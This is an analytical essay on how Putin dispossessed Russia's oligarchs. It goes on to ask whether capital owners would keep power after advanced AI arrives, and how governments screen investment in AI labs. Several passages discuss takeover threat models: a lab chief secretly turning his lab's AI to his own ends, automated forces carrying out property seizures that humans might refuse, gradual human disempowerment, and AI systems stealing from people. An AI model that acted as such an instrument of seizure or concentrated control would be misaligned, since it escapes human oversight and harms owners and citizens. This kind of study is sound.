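Berezovsky boasted afterwards that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. Treisman calculates that their main industrial companies had revenues equal to about 6% of GDP, and that a generous estimate of all their holdings might reach 15%. They did gain government posts, with Potanin becoming a deputy prime minister and Berezovsky joining the government's Security Council.

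The alliance didn't last long. In 1997 Potanin won an unusually honest auction for a stake in Svyazinvest, a telecommunications company. Gusinsky and Berezovsky responded by using their media to attack the ministers who had allowed it.

### Who chose Putin?

By 1999 Yeltsin was ill and unpopular. His likely successors included Yevgeny Primakov, a former prime minister who had allowed prosecutors to investigate Berezovsky. On 9 August Yeltsin made Putin prime minister and named him his preferred successor. Putin had been head of the FSB, the domestic security service, and few voters knew him.

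Berezovsky later claimed much of the credit for Putin's appointment, but Yeltsin made the decision, and Yeltsin's closest advisers, including his daughter Tatyana Dyachenko, had much more say in it than most oligarchs did. Berezovsky was more useful after the appointment, when he helped to organise Unity, a new party that supported Putin, and ORT spent months attacking Primakov and his allies. Gusinsky's NTV supported Primakov's side, so the oligarchs were already divided and only some of them had backed the new president.

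Events also did much to make Putin popular. After bombs destroyed apartment buildings in September, he launched a second war in Chechnya. The share of voters who wanted him as president rose from 2% in August to more than 40% in November. Yeltsin resigned on New Year's Eve, and Putin won the election in March with 53% of the vote.

### Two media owners go into exile

Armed police raided Gusinsky's offices on 11 May 2000, four days after Putin's inauguration. Prosecutors accused him of fraud and jailed him on 13 June. Other tycoons signed a letter on his behalf, and Putin criticised the detention. Prosecutors released him after three days but didn't drop the charges.

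In July, Gusinsky agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, for $300 million and the cancellation of debts. The press minister signed an annex promising to end the case against him. Once abroad, Gusinsky said he had signed under duress. Gazprom used his company's debts to take control of NTV in April 2001. In 2004, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had used his detention to pressure him into agreeing to sell.

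Berezovsky broke with Putin over plans to weaken regional governors. In July 2000 he gave up his seat in parliament and promised to build a "constructive opposition", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian moguls cry uncle as Putin puts squeeze on*. In August ORT criticised Putin's slow response to the sinking of the *Kursk*, a submarine with 118 men aboard. Prosecutors revived an old fraud case against Berezovsky, and he left the country that autumn. His stake in ORT passed to Roman Abramovich, his former business partner, who was still close to the Kremlin.

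Tompson thinks Berezovsky's earlier help to Putin made his position worse, because Putin didn't want to seem indebted to someone so unpopular. Berezovsky and Gusinsky had also used their media openly for politics, so other oligarchs could tell themselves that they were safe.

### The bargain of July 2000

The pressure soon spread to oligarchs who didn't own television channels. On 10 July 2000, prosecutors told Potanin that Oneximbank had underpaid for Norilsk Nickel by $140 million and should make up the difference. Over the next two days, the authorities announced tax cases against Lukoil and the carmaker AvtoVAZ, as Dikun recounts in *The Kremlin Changes the Oligarchs’ Diapers*. Frightened businessmen asked Putin for a meeting.

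Putin met 21 of the oligarchs on 28 July. Gusinsky, Berezovsky and Abramovich were not among them. Boris Nemtsov, a liberal politician, had drafted an agreement that would have bound both officials and businessmen, but nobody signed it. Putin said he didn't plan to reverse the privatisations, though he left the courts free to examine particular deals. Soon afterwards, the new cases were closed without explanation.

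People came to believe that Putin had offered to let the oligarchs keep their property if they stayed out of politics. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) describes this as a real pact that also required them to pay their taxes. Tompson is more sceptical. The published record of Putin's meeting with the oligarchs covers only his opening remarks, and everything else comes from people who were there. One official told Tompson that the real understandings were reached in private meetings with individual businessmen that summer.

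Even if the bargain existed, neither side could rely on it. No court could make Putin keep his word, and his promise became less believable as he grew stronger. The oligarchs couldn't easily leave politics either, since officials decided their taxes and licences. Anyone who stopped lobbying would have been at a disadvantage to rivals who continued.

### The break-up of Yukos

The oligarchs prospered after the meeting. Guriev and Rachinsky traced the owners of about 1,700 large companies in 2003 and found that the 22 biggest private groups accounted for 39% of the companies' sales and 42% of their jobs. Ten groups owned 60% of the Russian stock market, a higher concentration than in any other country with comparable data. These figures describe one point in time, and the sample left out smaller companies. Most owners of the 22 groups hadn't made their fortunes through loans for shares.

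Khodorkovsky led the richest of these groups, whose partners together held stakes worth an estimated $24.4 billion in spring 2004. He had turned Yukos into what many investors considered Russia's best-run company, after treating its minority shareholders badly in the 1990s. He also funded opposition parties and hinted at political ambitions. At a televised meeting in February 2003, he complained to Putin about official corruption. Yukos had agreed to merge with Abramovich's oil company, Sibneft, and planned to sell a large stake to an American oil company. That sale would have made it harder for the Kremlin to put pressure on Yukos.

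Police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July and Khodorkovsky himself on 25 October, when his plane stopped to refuel in Siberia. The tax authorities then demanded about $27 billion from Yukos. Tompson writes that many of the accusations were probably true, but that prosecutors could have made similar ones against hundreds of companies. Some of the charges covered disputes that Yukos had already settled with the state.

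In December 2004 the government auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, which produced most of Yukos's oil. The winner was an unknown company registered about two weeks earlier, and Rosneft, the state oil company, bought that company within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him.

### New owners and survivors

Rosneft's chairman was Igor Sechin, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Tompson identifies him as a leader of a Kremlin faction with roots in the security services. The faction had won many government posts during Putin's first term but controlled few businesses, so its members stood to gain from taking Yukos. Sergei Chemezov, who had served with Putin in the KGB, later ran Rostec, a state group that absorbed much of the arms industry. Men like these mostly ran state companies but didn't own them outright. Some of Putin's old friends from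 outside the security services, such as Arkady Rotenberg, became very rich as private contractors.

Several older oligarchs did well too. Abramovich abandoned the merger with Yukos, and in 2005 Gazprom paid about $13 billion for his group's share of Sibneft. In 2013 Mikhail Fridman and his partners received about $28 billion from Rosneft for their half of another oil company, TNK-BP. Potanin kept his stake in Norilsk Nickel, and in 2022 he bought a large stake in Tinkoff Bank from its founder, Oleg Tinkov. Tinkov had condemned the invasion of Ukraine and said he had to sell the stake for a fraction of its value.

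These men gave up independent politics, but they still had to help the government when it asked. Abramovich served as governor of Chukotka, a remote Arctic region, until 2008. Guriev and Rachinsky describe how oligarchs made "voluntary" donations of $10 million each to renovate a palace in St Petersburg. The renovation cost $300 million, though a private company had offered to do the work for $56 million.

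### The seizures since 2022

Loyalty has offered much less protection since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Prosecutors have asked courts to confiscate hundreds of private companies, usually on the grounds that they were privatised illegally, that their owners were corrupt or that foreigners controlled them. The law firm NSP puts the total value at about 3.9 trillion roubles ($50 billion) by June 2025, according to OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia*. The estimate is rough because Russia has no central register of these seizures and some hearings are secret.

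Vadim Moshkovich, a former senator who founded the farming company Rusagro, was among the businessmen who met Putin on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Police arrested him in 2025, and he denies fraud and bribery. In May 2026 a court confiscated his family's 49% stake in Rusagro over an allegation, reported by The Straits Times, that he had run a business while holding public office. By June the state had taken $7.6 billion of assets linked to him, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026).

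Konstantin Strukov, a regional politician from the ruling party, lost the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto in July 2025. The government first asked 162 billion roubles for his stake and related assets. According to *A major redistribution of property is underway in Russia*, by the Ukrainian outlet Babel, the government eventually accepted 93.2 billion from a company owned by Ruslan Baisarov, a businessman with ties to the leader of Chechnya.

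Russian officials deny they are reversing privatisation. The prosecutor general said in 2024 that 15 defence companies had left state ownership unlawfully and that the courts had returned them, according to The Moscow Times (2024). But Mint's *Why is Russia seizing private businesses to bankroll its war in Ukraine?* cites a researcher who found that more than 90% of confiscated assets go to state companies or people with long-standing ties to Putin. Seizures made up about 40% of the value of all Russian takeovers in 2026, up from 7% in 2024.

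### Why couldn't the oligarchs stop him?

Putin could defeat any one oligarch because he controlled the police and courts, but Yeltsin had the same power. In December 1994, armed men from Yeltsin's security service confronted Gusinsky's guards outside his Moscow office, and Gusinsky moved to London for several months. Little more than a year later, Yeltsin needed Gusinsky's television channel, NTV, for his re-election campaign.

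The bigger change was that the president needed the oligarchs less. Putin was popular in his own right, and he no longer depended on their television channels once the state controlled them. He still had to avoid frightening investors, which is probably why he acted against only one or two oligarchs at a time.

The oligarchs' unpopularity made this easier. In a July 2003 poll that Guriev and Rachinsky cite, 88% of Russians thought all large fortunes were illegal and 77% wanted at least a partial review of privatisation. Almost every owner had also done something in the 1990s that a prosecutor could use. But Moshkovich built much of his business later and still lost it, so tainted privatisations can't be the whole explanation. The more basic problem was that no court would protect an owner, however he had acquired his property.

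Oil revenue helps to explain the timing of some of these events. The average price of oil more than doubled between 1998 and 2000, which left the government less dependent on loans from bankers and more able to attack owners. Rising prices also made Yukos more valuable to seize. Seizures have increased again while the war strains Russia's finances, which has given the government more reason to take assets. The economist Andrei Yakovlev told the Wall Street Journal that groups close to the Kremlin are now fighting over a shrinking pie.

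Rivalry among the oligarchs made resistance much harder. In the coalition models, weaker players can combine to expel a stronger one, but the oligarchs had no force of their own and expected to gain from one another's defeats. An owner who defended Yukos risked a tax case, while one who kept quiet might get some of the company's assets. Putin also presented each victim as an exception and then appeared as the protector of the others. He said very little during the first months of the attack on Yukos, and the company's supporters avoided criticising him because they hoped he would step in.

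In November 2023 dozens of business leaders told Putin privately that the seizures were frightening, according to The Moscow Times' *Business Leaders Voice Alarm to Putin Over ‘Frightening’ Nationalizations* (2023), and officials tried to reassure them. There were 40 confiscations in 2023 and 37 in 2024, but nearly 70 in 2025, according to research cited in bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires*.

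## Would capital keep its bargaining power against whoever controls advanced AI?

Russian owners lost their companies because Putin controlled the police and courts and did not need any particular owner. Some economists and AI writers nevertheless expect owners of capital to become more powerful than ever once AI can do most human work, while others expect them to lose their property as the shareholders of Yukos did. Capital here means productive things such as factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that buys them. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone will still enforce property rights.

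### Why owners might gain

Production currently needs both workers and equipment. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so each extra hammer earns its owner less, while carpenters become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains that this has limited how far rich people can pull ahead by saving. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received 20% to 40% of national income, and workers the rest.

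Full automation would remove that limit. A robot can use the third hammer and then build another robot, so extra capital keeps earning money without extra workers. Trammell and Patel expect almost all income to go to owners eventually. Wages might still be high, but they would be a tiny share of total income, so people who started with nothing could no longer catch up by working and saving.

Suppose one family has $1 billion and another has $10,000, and both reinvest everything at 20% a year. Ten years later they have about $6.2 billion and $62,000, so the first family is still 100,000 times richer. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the argument that everyone gets about equally good investment advice from AI, so everyone's capital grows at the same rate. Trammell and Patel think the gap would widen, because rich people tend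 to save more and can buy into private companies that ordinary savers can't. If the richer family earned 25% a year instead, it would be about 150,000 times richer after ten years.

Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, adds in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today. A rich person may not recognise the best scientist, and the best scientist may not want to work for them. If an AI system matched that scientist, anyone with enough chips could run as many copies as they liked. To show how hard it is to buy talent now, Laine cites Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and still fell far behind. One reader, replying to the post, disputes his claim that SpaceX was short of money by comparison. OpenAI may be a better example, because in 2017 Elon Musk could pay for chips but couldn't make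 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman accept his terms.

Laine concludes that people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour would have a permanent advantage. He expects them to have more power than today's rich over what gets built and discovered, but not necessarily over other people, as long as liberal institutions stay strong. Owning most of an economy would let the owners buy lawful influence very cheaply, but it is not a power grab.

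### Why property might not protect them

This argument works only if owners can still enforce their claims. Patel acknowledges in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. A shareholder has no physical control over a data centre, so he relies on a court to recognise his claim and on the police to carry out the court's order.

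OpenAI warned its investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning was in the operating agreement of the subsidiary in which Microsoft invested, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with the legal scholar Rose Chan Loui. OpenAI also told investors to think of their money as a donation, and it reserved the right to reinvest all of its cash flow, so it could have kept paying them nothing without breaking a promise.

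OpenAI didn't explain why money's role might change. Money might matter less because AI had made most goods cheap, which would do investors little harm, or because the people who controlled AI no longer needed to pay anyone. Lawyers write alarming warnings to protect companies from lawsuits, and investors put billions into OpenAI despite this one. OpenAI's later plans assumed that shares would keep their value. Before its 2025 restructuring, it said its nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion and the nonprofit's resources would grow with the company.

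Laine's essay on capital also raises a different worry, which *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) later develops. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies everywhere would have less reason to look after people, much as governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and often treat them badly. Laine is mainly concerned about workers, but a ruler who no longer needed an investor's money would have just as little reason to look after the investor.

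*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anybody plotting against them. Governments currently need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and draft and apply the law. AI could take over each of these roles, and a government that refused to let it might fall behind its rivals. An automated force might also carry out an order to seize property that human soldiers and police officers could refuse.

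The same process could weaken owners even if nobody took their property. Companies would increasingly let AI choose investments and suppliers, because human managers would be too slow. An investor could then own part of a very profitable company without knowing what it was doing. Kulveit and colleagues call one possible result relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than before but have less and less say over the economy.

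Neither outcome is certain. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions as an unlikely but very serious risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If social conflict interrupted chip production or investment, whoever controlled them would become important again.

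### Old money in a new economy

Owners could also lose their position even if the courts worked perfectly. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, by the blogger Beren, compares them to 18th-century landed aristocrats. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when industrialisation began, but industrialists overtook them within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and many of the most profitable businesses were new and needed little outside money. Investors also knew far less about each business than the people running it.

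Beren argues that the old owners' share shrinks quickly unless they capture nearly all new wealth. He thinks they typically capture less than half, and expects their share to fall geometrically. The decline would be slower than he expects, because the old wealth doesn't disappear. If an economy doubles and the old owners get half of the new wealth, their share falls from 100% to 75%. If it grows a hundredfold, their share falls to about 50%. Faster growth is therefore more dangerous for an owner who has invested in the wrong companies.

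Some of Beren's readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this overlooks the families who lost everything, such as the French royal family. Even the families that stayed rich are only partly reassuring to a patron, since most of them kept their country houses but lost their political power.

Another reader thought that owners would keep their share if AI systems worked loyally for them, because owners would no longer depend on managers who knew more than they did. But a lab's AI systems could obey its chief executive perfectly and still ignore its shareholders, who don't write the instructions and would have no direct way to change them during a few months of rapid progress.

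### A bargain between a lab and a data-centre owner

Suppose a lab and the owner of a large data centre can make 100 together. Without a deal, the lab could make 40 with the few chips it has, and the owner could make 20 by renting to other customers. These outside options add up to 60, so a deal creates an extra 40. If they split the extra 40 equally, the lab gets 60 and the owner gets 40.

Suppose the lab builds its own data centre, or finds a way to use far fewer chips, and can make 80 alone. The outside options now add up to 100, so a deal creates nothing extra. The lab gets 80 and the owner falls to 20, without anyone breaking a promise or a law.

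A lab that can seize the data centre has an even better alternative to paying for it. If seizure destroys 10 in value through damage, lost staff and trouble with other governments, the lab would end up with 90 and the owner with nothing. An agreement would avoid that loss, and splitting the 10 evenly would give the lab 95 and the owner 5.

| Situation | Lab without a deal | Owner without a deal | Lab's share | Owner's share |
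|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab needs the data centre | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| A rival lab offers the owner 50 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| The lab can supply itself | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| The lab can seize the data centre at a cost of 10 | 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

The more a lab needs an owner's asset, the more the owner can charge while the law holds, but the greater the risk of seizure if the lab can ignore the courts. If a lab can make 100 with a data centre and only 40 without it, it has to pay the owner well, but it would also rather seize the data centre than do without it, as long as seizure costs less than 60. If the lab can make 80 alone, seizure is worthwhile only if it costs less than 20.

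The computing capacity an owner sells may also make the lab less dependent on the owner. Suppose this year's capacity enables the lab to make 80 a year alone for the following ten years. The owner's share then drops from 40 to 20 in each of those years, a total loss of 200. The lab can't cover that out of this year's 100, so it would have to promise payments from later years, when it will no longer need the owner. Working courts could enforce such a promise. Without them, the owner is in the same position as the financier in the four-player coalition, who shouldn't help the lab chief become strong enough to expel him.

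### Rivals and scarce assets

A second frontier lab raises what the owner can charge, as the table shows. It also makes seizure harder. In the online debate about *On owning galaxies*, an essay that doubts property rights would survive superintelligence, one participant argues that a chief executive could secretly turn his lab's AI to his own purposes only if he had a decisive lead, because otherwise other companies and countries could stop him together.

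Chip and energy owners benefit most from competition between labs, since each lab wants to keep their supplies away from the others. A financier can also threaten to back a competitor, but the lab can look for another investor, whose money would be just as useful. Passive shareholders can spread their money across several labs, which protects them against picking the wrong one but doesn't help if the winning lab ignores its own shareholders.

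Owners of scarce assets can take some encouragement from history. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that most of the profits from a new technology go to the owners of things that complement it, rather than to its developers. They also mention an estimate that AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year. At that rate, chips worth $10 billion today would be worth about $3.4 billion in three years. A company that owns only today's chips could therefore lose its bargaining power quickly, while one that makes next year's chips would keep it for longer.

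Much of that fall in value presumably happens because better chips become available. If chip makers stopped supplying a lab, its existing chips would stay useful for longer, which slightly weakens the threat to cut off supply. A power station doesn't lose value in this way. One of Laine's readers contrasted cash, whose value depends on a central bank and on AI systems still accepting it as payment, with a nuclear plant that powers AI.

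### Access that an owner can withdraw

Power and cloud companies can cut off a service the lab is already using, while chip makers and financiers can withhold only what they haven't yet delivered or paid. Ordinary shareholders have nothing to withhold, and if they sell their shares, the lab keeps the money it raised.

An owner who can withdraw access can also make seizure more expensive. If the owner could disable the data centre before losing it, the cost of seizing it might rise from 10 to 50, leaving the lab with only 50. If they made a deal instead and split the saving equally, the lab would get 75 and the owner 25, five times what the owner would get when seizure cost 10.

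Trammell and Patel similarly argue that ordinary citizens might keep some power once they are no longer needed for production, if they could still cause serious damage. A critical reader replied that governments would have good reason to get rid of anyone who posed such a threat. The data-centre owner faces the same danger. An insider or ruler who knew about a shutdown switch would try to take control of it first, perhaps by bribing or arresting the engineers. An owner with equipment in several countries would be harder to surprise.

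### How fast AI improves

Beren expects the transition to last decades or even centuries if chips, energy and construction limit how fast AI can spread. A lab would then have to return to its suppliers and financiers many times, and they could ask for better terms whenever they saw it becoming independent of them. A slow transition would also give governments time to tax capital more heavily, and new companies time to overtake old ones.

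A sudden jump in AI capability would favour the insiders. If AI sped up its own research as quickly as Davidson thinks possible, a lab could get much more out of the chips it already had, and might go from making 40 alone to making 80 before its supplier noticed. Financiers would have little time to renegotiate, and passive shareholders might have to wait months for the next annual meeting.

Owners of chips and energy would still have some influence after a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because a lab that had designed a robot army would need materials, electricity and factories to build it. But a government that had already decided to help the lab could order the owners to cooperate.

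### Who commands the police?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that even actors who could easily seize property have reason not to, because once seizure becomes normal, everyone fears being next. He applies this to AI systems that might steal from people, but the same fear could also restrain the leaders of several labs if they all owned shares, data centres and patents.

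The argument depends on owners defending one another, which Russia's oligarchs mostly didn't do. It also depends on whoever seizes property fearing that their own will be seized next, and a single ruler with an obedient army doesn't have that fear. The AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) also covers the possibility of seizing only part of what people own, which a ruler could do by targeting one or two owners at a time, as Putin did.

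Rulers have often protected owners to encourage investment. Full automation could weaken this incentive. In Trammell and Patel's model, robots and factories can produce more robots and factories without human workers. A ruler who seized enough of them could reinvest the output himself, so he would have less to lose if private investors took their money elsewhere. Their threat to leave would matter more if he still needed chips or minerals from countries he didn't control.

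Financiers can use new investment to shift their capital between countries more quickly when returns are high. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries who starts putting all his new investment in one of them. If capital earns 5% a year, he needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other country. If it earns 100%, he needs less than a year. Higher returns therefore help a financier who sees trouble coming, but they don't let him move a data centre that soldiers have already surrounded.

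Governments could also take part of owners' wealth lawfully. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts through the main proposals for sharing that wealth more widely. Owners taxed by an elected government could still sue, lobby and campaign for a different policy, whereas a ruler who had removed those checks could impose whatever terms he liked.

Passive shareholders are in the weakest position because they have only a legal claim, and an insider might not even need to cancel that claim to take most of its value. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* contrasts nobles who lost property to revolutionaries with an imagined group who lose it because other nobles have made the laws too complicated. A chief executive with a compliant court could do something similar by issuing himself new shares. If a company has 100 shares and he issues himself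 another 900, an investor who owned 10% now owns 1%. He could also leave the shareholders' stakes intact but move the best models to a company of his own.

Some wealthy owners might keep their wealth because the insider needed their help to take power. A participant in the *On owning galaxies* debate argues that the head of a lab couldn't seize power alone, and that government and business leaders who joined him would probably want to keep money because they already had a lot of it. He quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which even the richest tycoons "will always be below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". A chip maker or major financier might bargain its way into that circle before the insider became strong enough to refuse. Ordinary shareholders would depend on the circle's members to preserve everyone's shares along with their own.

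## Can governments see and block who invests in AI developers?

A patron who wants a place among a lab's insiders will probably need to invest in the lab first, and governments can sometimes block that investment. Their main tool is foreign investment screening, in which officials review foreign purchases and stakes and can block them or set conditions. Legislators designed it mostly to keep foreign states away from military technology and secrets, so it works best against a foreign buyer who wants control. It works much less well against a domestic billionaire or a foreign fund that wants only a share of the profits.

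### How American screening works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments led by the Treasury. It reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business, and the president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. Under the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), CFIUS can also review some stakes that are too small to give the investor control.

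These smaller stakes can be reviewed only in companies that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab would probably qualify, if only because it holds personal data about so many Americans. The investor must also get more than shares. White & Case's *CFIUS* lists access to non-public technical information, and a board seat, an observer's place or the right to nominate someone to the board. Involvement in important decisions about the technology or data also counts, but voting shares does not.

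Most filings are voluntary, and CFIUS can open a review without one. But according to the law firm Skadden (2020), filing is mandatory if an investor gets at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business and a foreign government holds at least 49% of the votes in the investor. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a quarter of the company would have cost $213 billion, so a state fund could invest a huge amount without meeting this test. Some investments in companies with export-controlled technology also require a filing.

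Investing through a fund makes it easier to stay outside the rules. Suppose a Gulf state provides $900 million of a $1 billion fund that an American firm manages, and the fund buys shares in a lab. The state will receive most of the profit, but CFIUS won't treat its stake as a covered investment if the American manager makes all the decisions and the state gets no technical information or say over the lab. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific clarification for investment funds* lets the state sit on the fund's advisory committee, provided the committee can't control the manager's decisions and the state can't choose or dismiss the manager by itself. The 49% test for mandatory filing also depends on who controls the manager, not on who supplied the money.

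CFIUS now asks more about the people behind these funds. It used to accept a summary of passive investors with less than 5%, but Covington (2023), another law firm, warned that it might now demand details of every one. This scrutiny helps only when CFIUS has a deal to review.

### Gulf money in the labs

MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026 Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI, and its stake became SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged. Japan's SoftBank, which owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, probably has the largest known foreign stake in a lab.

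Anthropic was more cautious at first. In 2024 it reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy Anthropic shares from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. By July 2025 Dario Amodei wanted Gulf money, according to an internal message that WIRED obtained. He told staff that he would seek purely financial investments, but worried that the hope of more money later could make it harder to refuse an investor's other requests. CFIUS's tests don't cover that kind of influence, because the investor never acquires a formal right.

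The public knows little about whether CFIUS reviewed any of these stakes or set conditions, because the law requires it to keep filings confidential. More is known about its reviews of investments in two AI chip companies. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made a fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its shares in Rain AI, a start-up that Sam Altman had backed. Cerebras delayed its stock market listing in 2024 while CFIUS examined an investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that Tahnoon also chairs. The companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

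Other investors have designed their deals to avoid a review. When Paramount bid for Warner Bros. Discovery in December 2025, funds from Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and Qatar agreed to take non-voting shares and no board seats. Paramount told shareholders that this put the funds' roughly $24 billion outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. In a way the law worked, since the funds gave up rights that would have helped them steer the company. But they could still offer or refuse money the next time Paramount needed it.

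Investors in data centres can also avoid CFIUS review, which covers purchases of existing American businesses but generally not new ones that foreigners build. MGX was one of the first investors in OpenAI's Stargate venture. OpenAI also plans to use part of a campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, which isn't an American business. The US government can still block that project by refusing the export licences it needs for advanced American chips.

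### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act goes further in covering British investors as well as foreign ones, whatever the size of the deal, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. An investor who wants more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI, must get approval before completing the deal. The government can also call in a smaller stake for review, up to five years after the deal closes, if the stake gives the investor material influence.

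Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and issued nine final orders, one of which blocked an acquisition. White & Case's *UK FDI* counts 60 call-ins, four of them for deals that nobody had notified. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government Publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) reports that AI's share of call-ins fell from 21% to 7%, or about 4 of the 60, while data infrastructure's share rose from 11% to 30%, or about 18. The public can't tell which labs, if any, were involved, because the government doesn't have to publish anything about a deal until it makes a final order.

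Britain plans to make the same shift. In March 2026 the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) set out a narrower definition of AI, which would exempt most companies that only use AI systems made by others. Frontier labs would remain covered because they create the systems. The new rules would also cover data centres run for other companies. The existing rules apply until the new ones take effect.

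The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) entered into force in July 2026, but most of it won't apply until 17 January 2028. Every member state will then have to screen foreign investments in companies that research or develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models, though national governments will still make the decisions. Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026) notes that all 27 member states already screen investments in some form, so the main effect is a common minimum list of sectors and risks.

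| | United States | United Kingdom | EU from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose investments? | Foreigners' | Anyone's | Non-EU investors', including through EU subsidiaries |
| When does a minority stake count? | It brings a board role, technical information or a say in decisions | It brings material influence | The investor can materially affect the company's decisions |
| Who decides? | CFIUS, or the president if it wants to block a deal | A minister | Each national government |

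The European regulation covers more kinds of influence than the American rules do. It includes influence gained through contracts, such as "leverage resulting from supplier relationships", which describes the position of a cloud company that supplies a lab and owns part of it. Under the regulation, governments should also consider whether it is unclear who owns the investor, and whether the deal threatens elections or a diverse media, including social platforms.

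However, it doesn't cover purely financial stakes or investors that no one outside the EU controls. Governments can also choose whether to screen investments in new facilities. The large AI campus near Paris that MGX is helping to finance seems to be such a facility.

### What shareholders must disclose

A listed lab discloses much more about its investors than a private one. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) used Anthropic's prospectus to show that AMD's purchase of $2.5 billion in shares counted towards its earlier promise to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic deployed AMD chips. An arm of the chip maker TSMC also bought shares in the private sale alongside the public offering.

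Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed American company's voting shares must report it. Elon Musk passed 5% of Twitter on 14 March 2022 and had ten days to file. He filed on 4 April, when he owned 9.2%, and three weeks later Twitter agreed to sell him the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, alleged that he had saved at least $150 million by buying shares before the news raised their price. In May 2026 he agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle the case, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). That is 1% of the alleged saving, so the penalty would hardly deter someone who wanted to build a stake secretly.

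The SEC has since cut the deadline to five business days, but the rule still has large gaps. In a company worth $2 trillion with one class of shares, an investor could own almost $100 billion of stock without crossing the 5% threshold. Large investment managers have to report their holdings every quarter, but a billionaire who manages only his own money doesn't. Investors who agree to act together must add up their stakes, though regulators may struggle to prove an unwritten agreement.

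The 5% rule also doesn't cover non-voting shares, so it wouldn't by itself have made Amazon or Google report their stakes in Anthropic. Those stakes appear in the prospectus.

Shell companies became harder to trace in 2025. A 2021 law had required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Treasury's database was not public, but police and national security agencies could search it. The law didn't cover the labs, which were too large, but it did cover many shell companies that a patron might use to hold his shares. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out American owners.

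From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to disclose their major owners. Its ownership section, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a private developer to name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI will have to name its main shareholders if it is still private, while Anthropic may have nobody to name. It is unclear whether SpaceX must name Musk, who has more than 80% of the votes, because the section doesn't specify whether votes count as an ownership interest.

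A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. New York must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the section doesn't clearly require it to publish their owners' names. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their owners, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states' rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports are identical.

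### Patrons who escape the rules

CFIUS reviews foreign investment, so it couldn't object if an American patron bought 40% of a private lab. Competition authorities get advance notice of many large purchases of voting shares, but they look for harm to competition. The patron could also stay out of the ownership records by paying for political campaigns instead of buying shares, using a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

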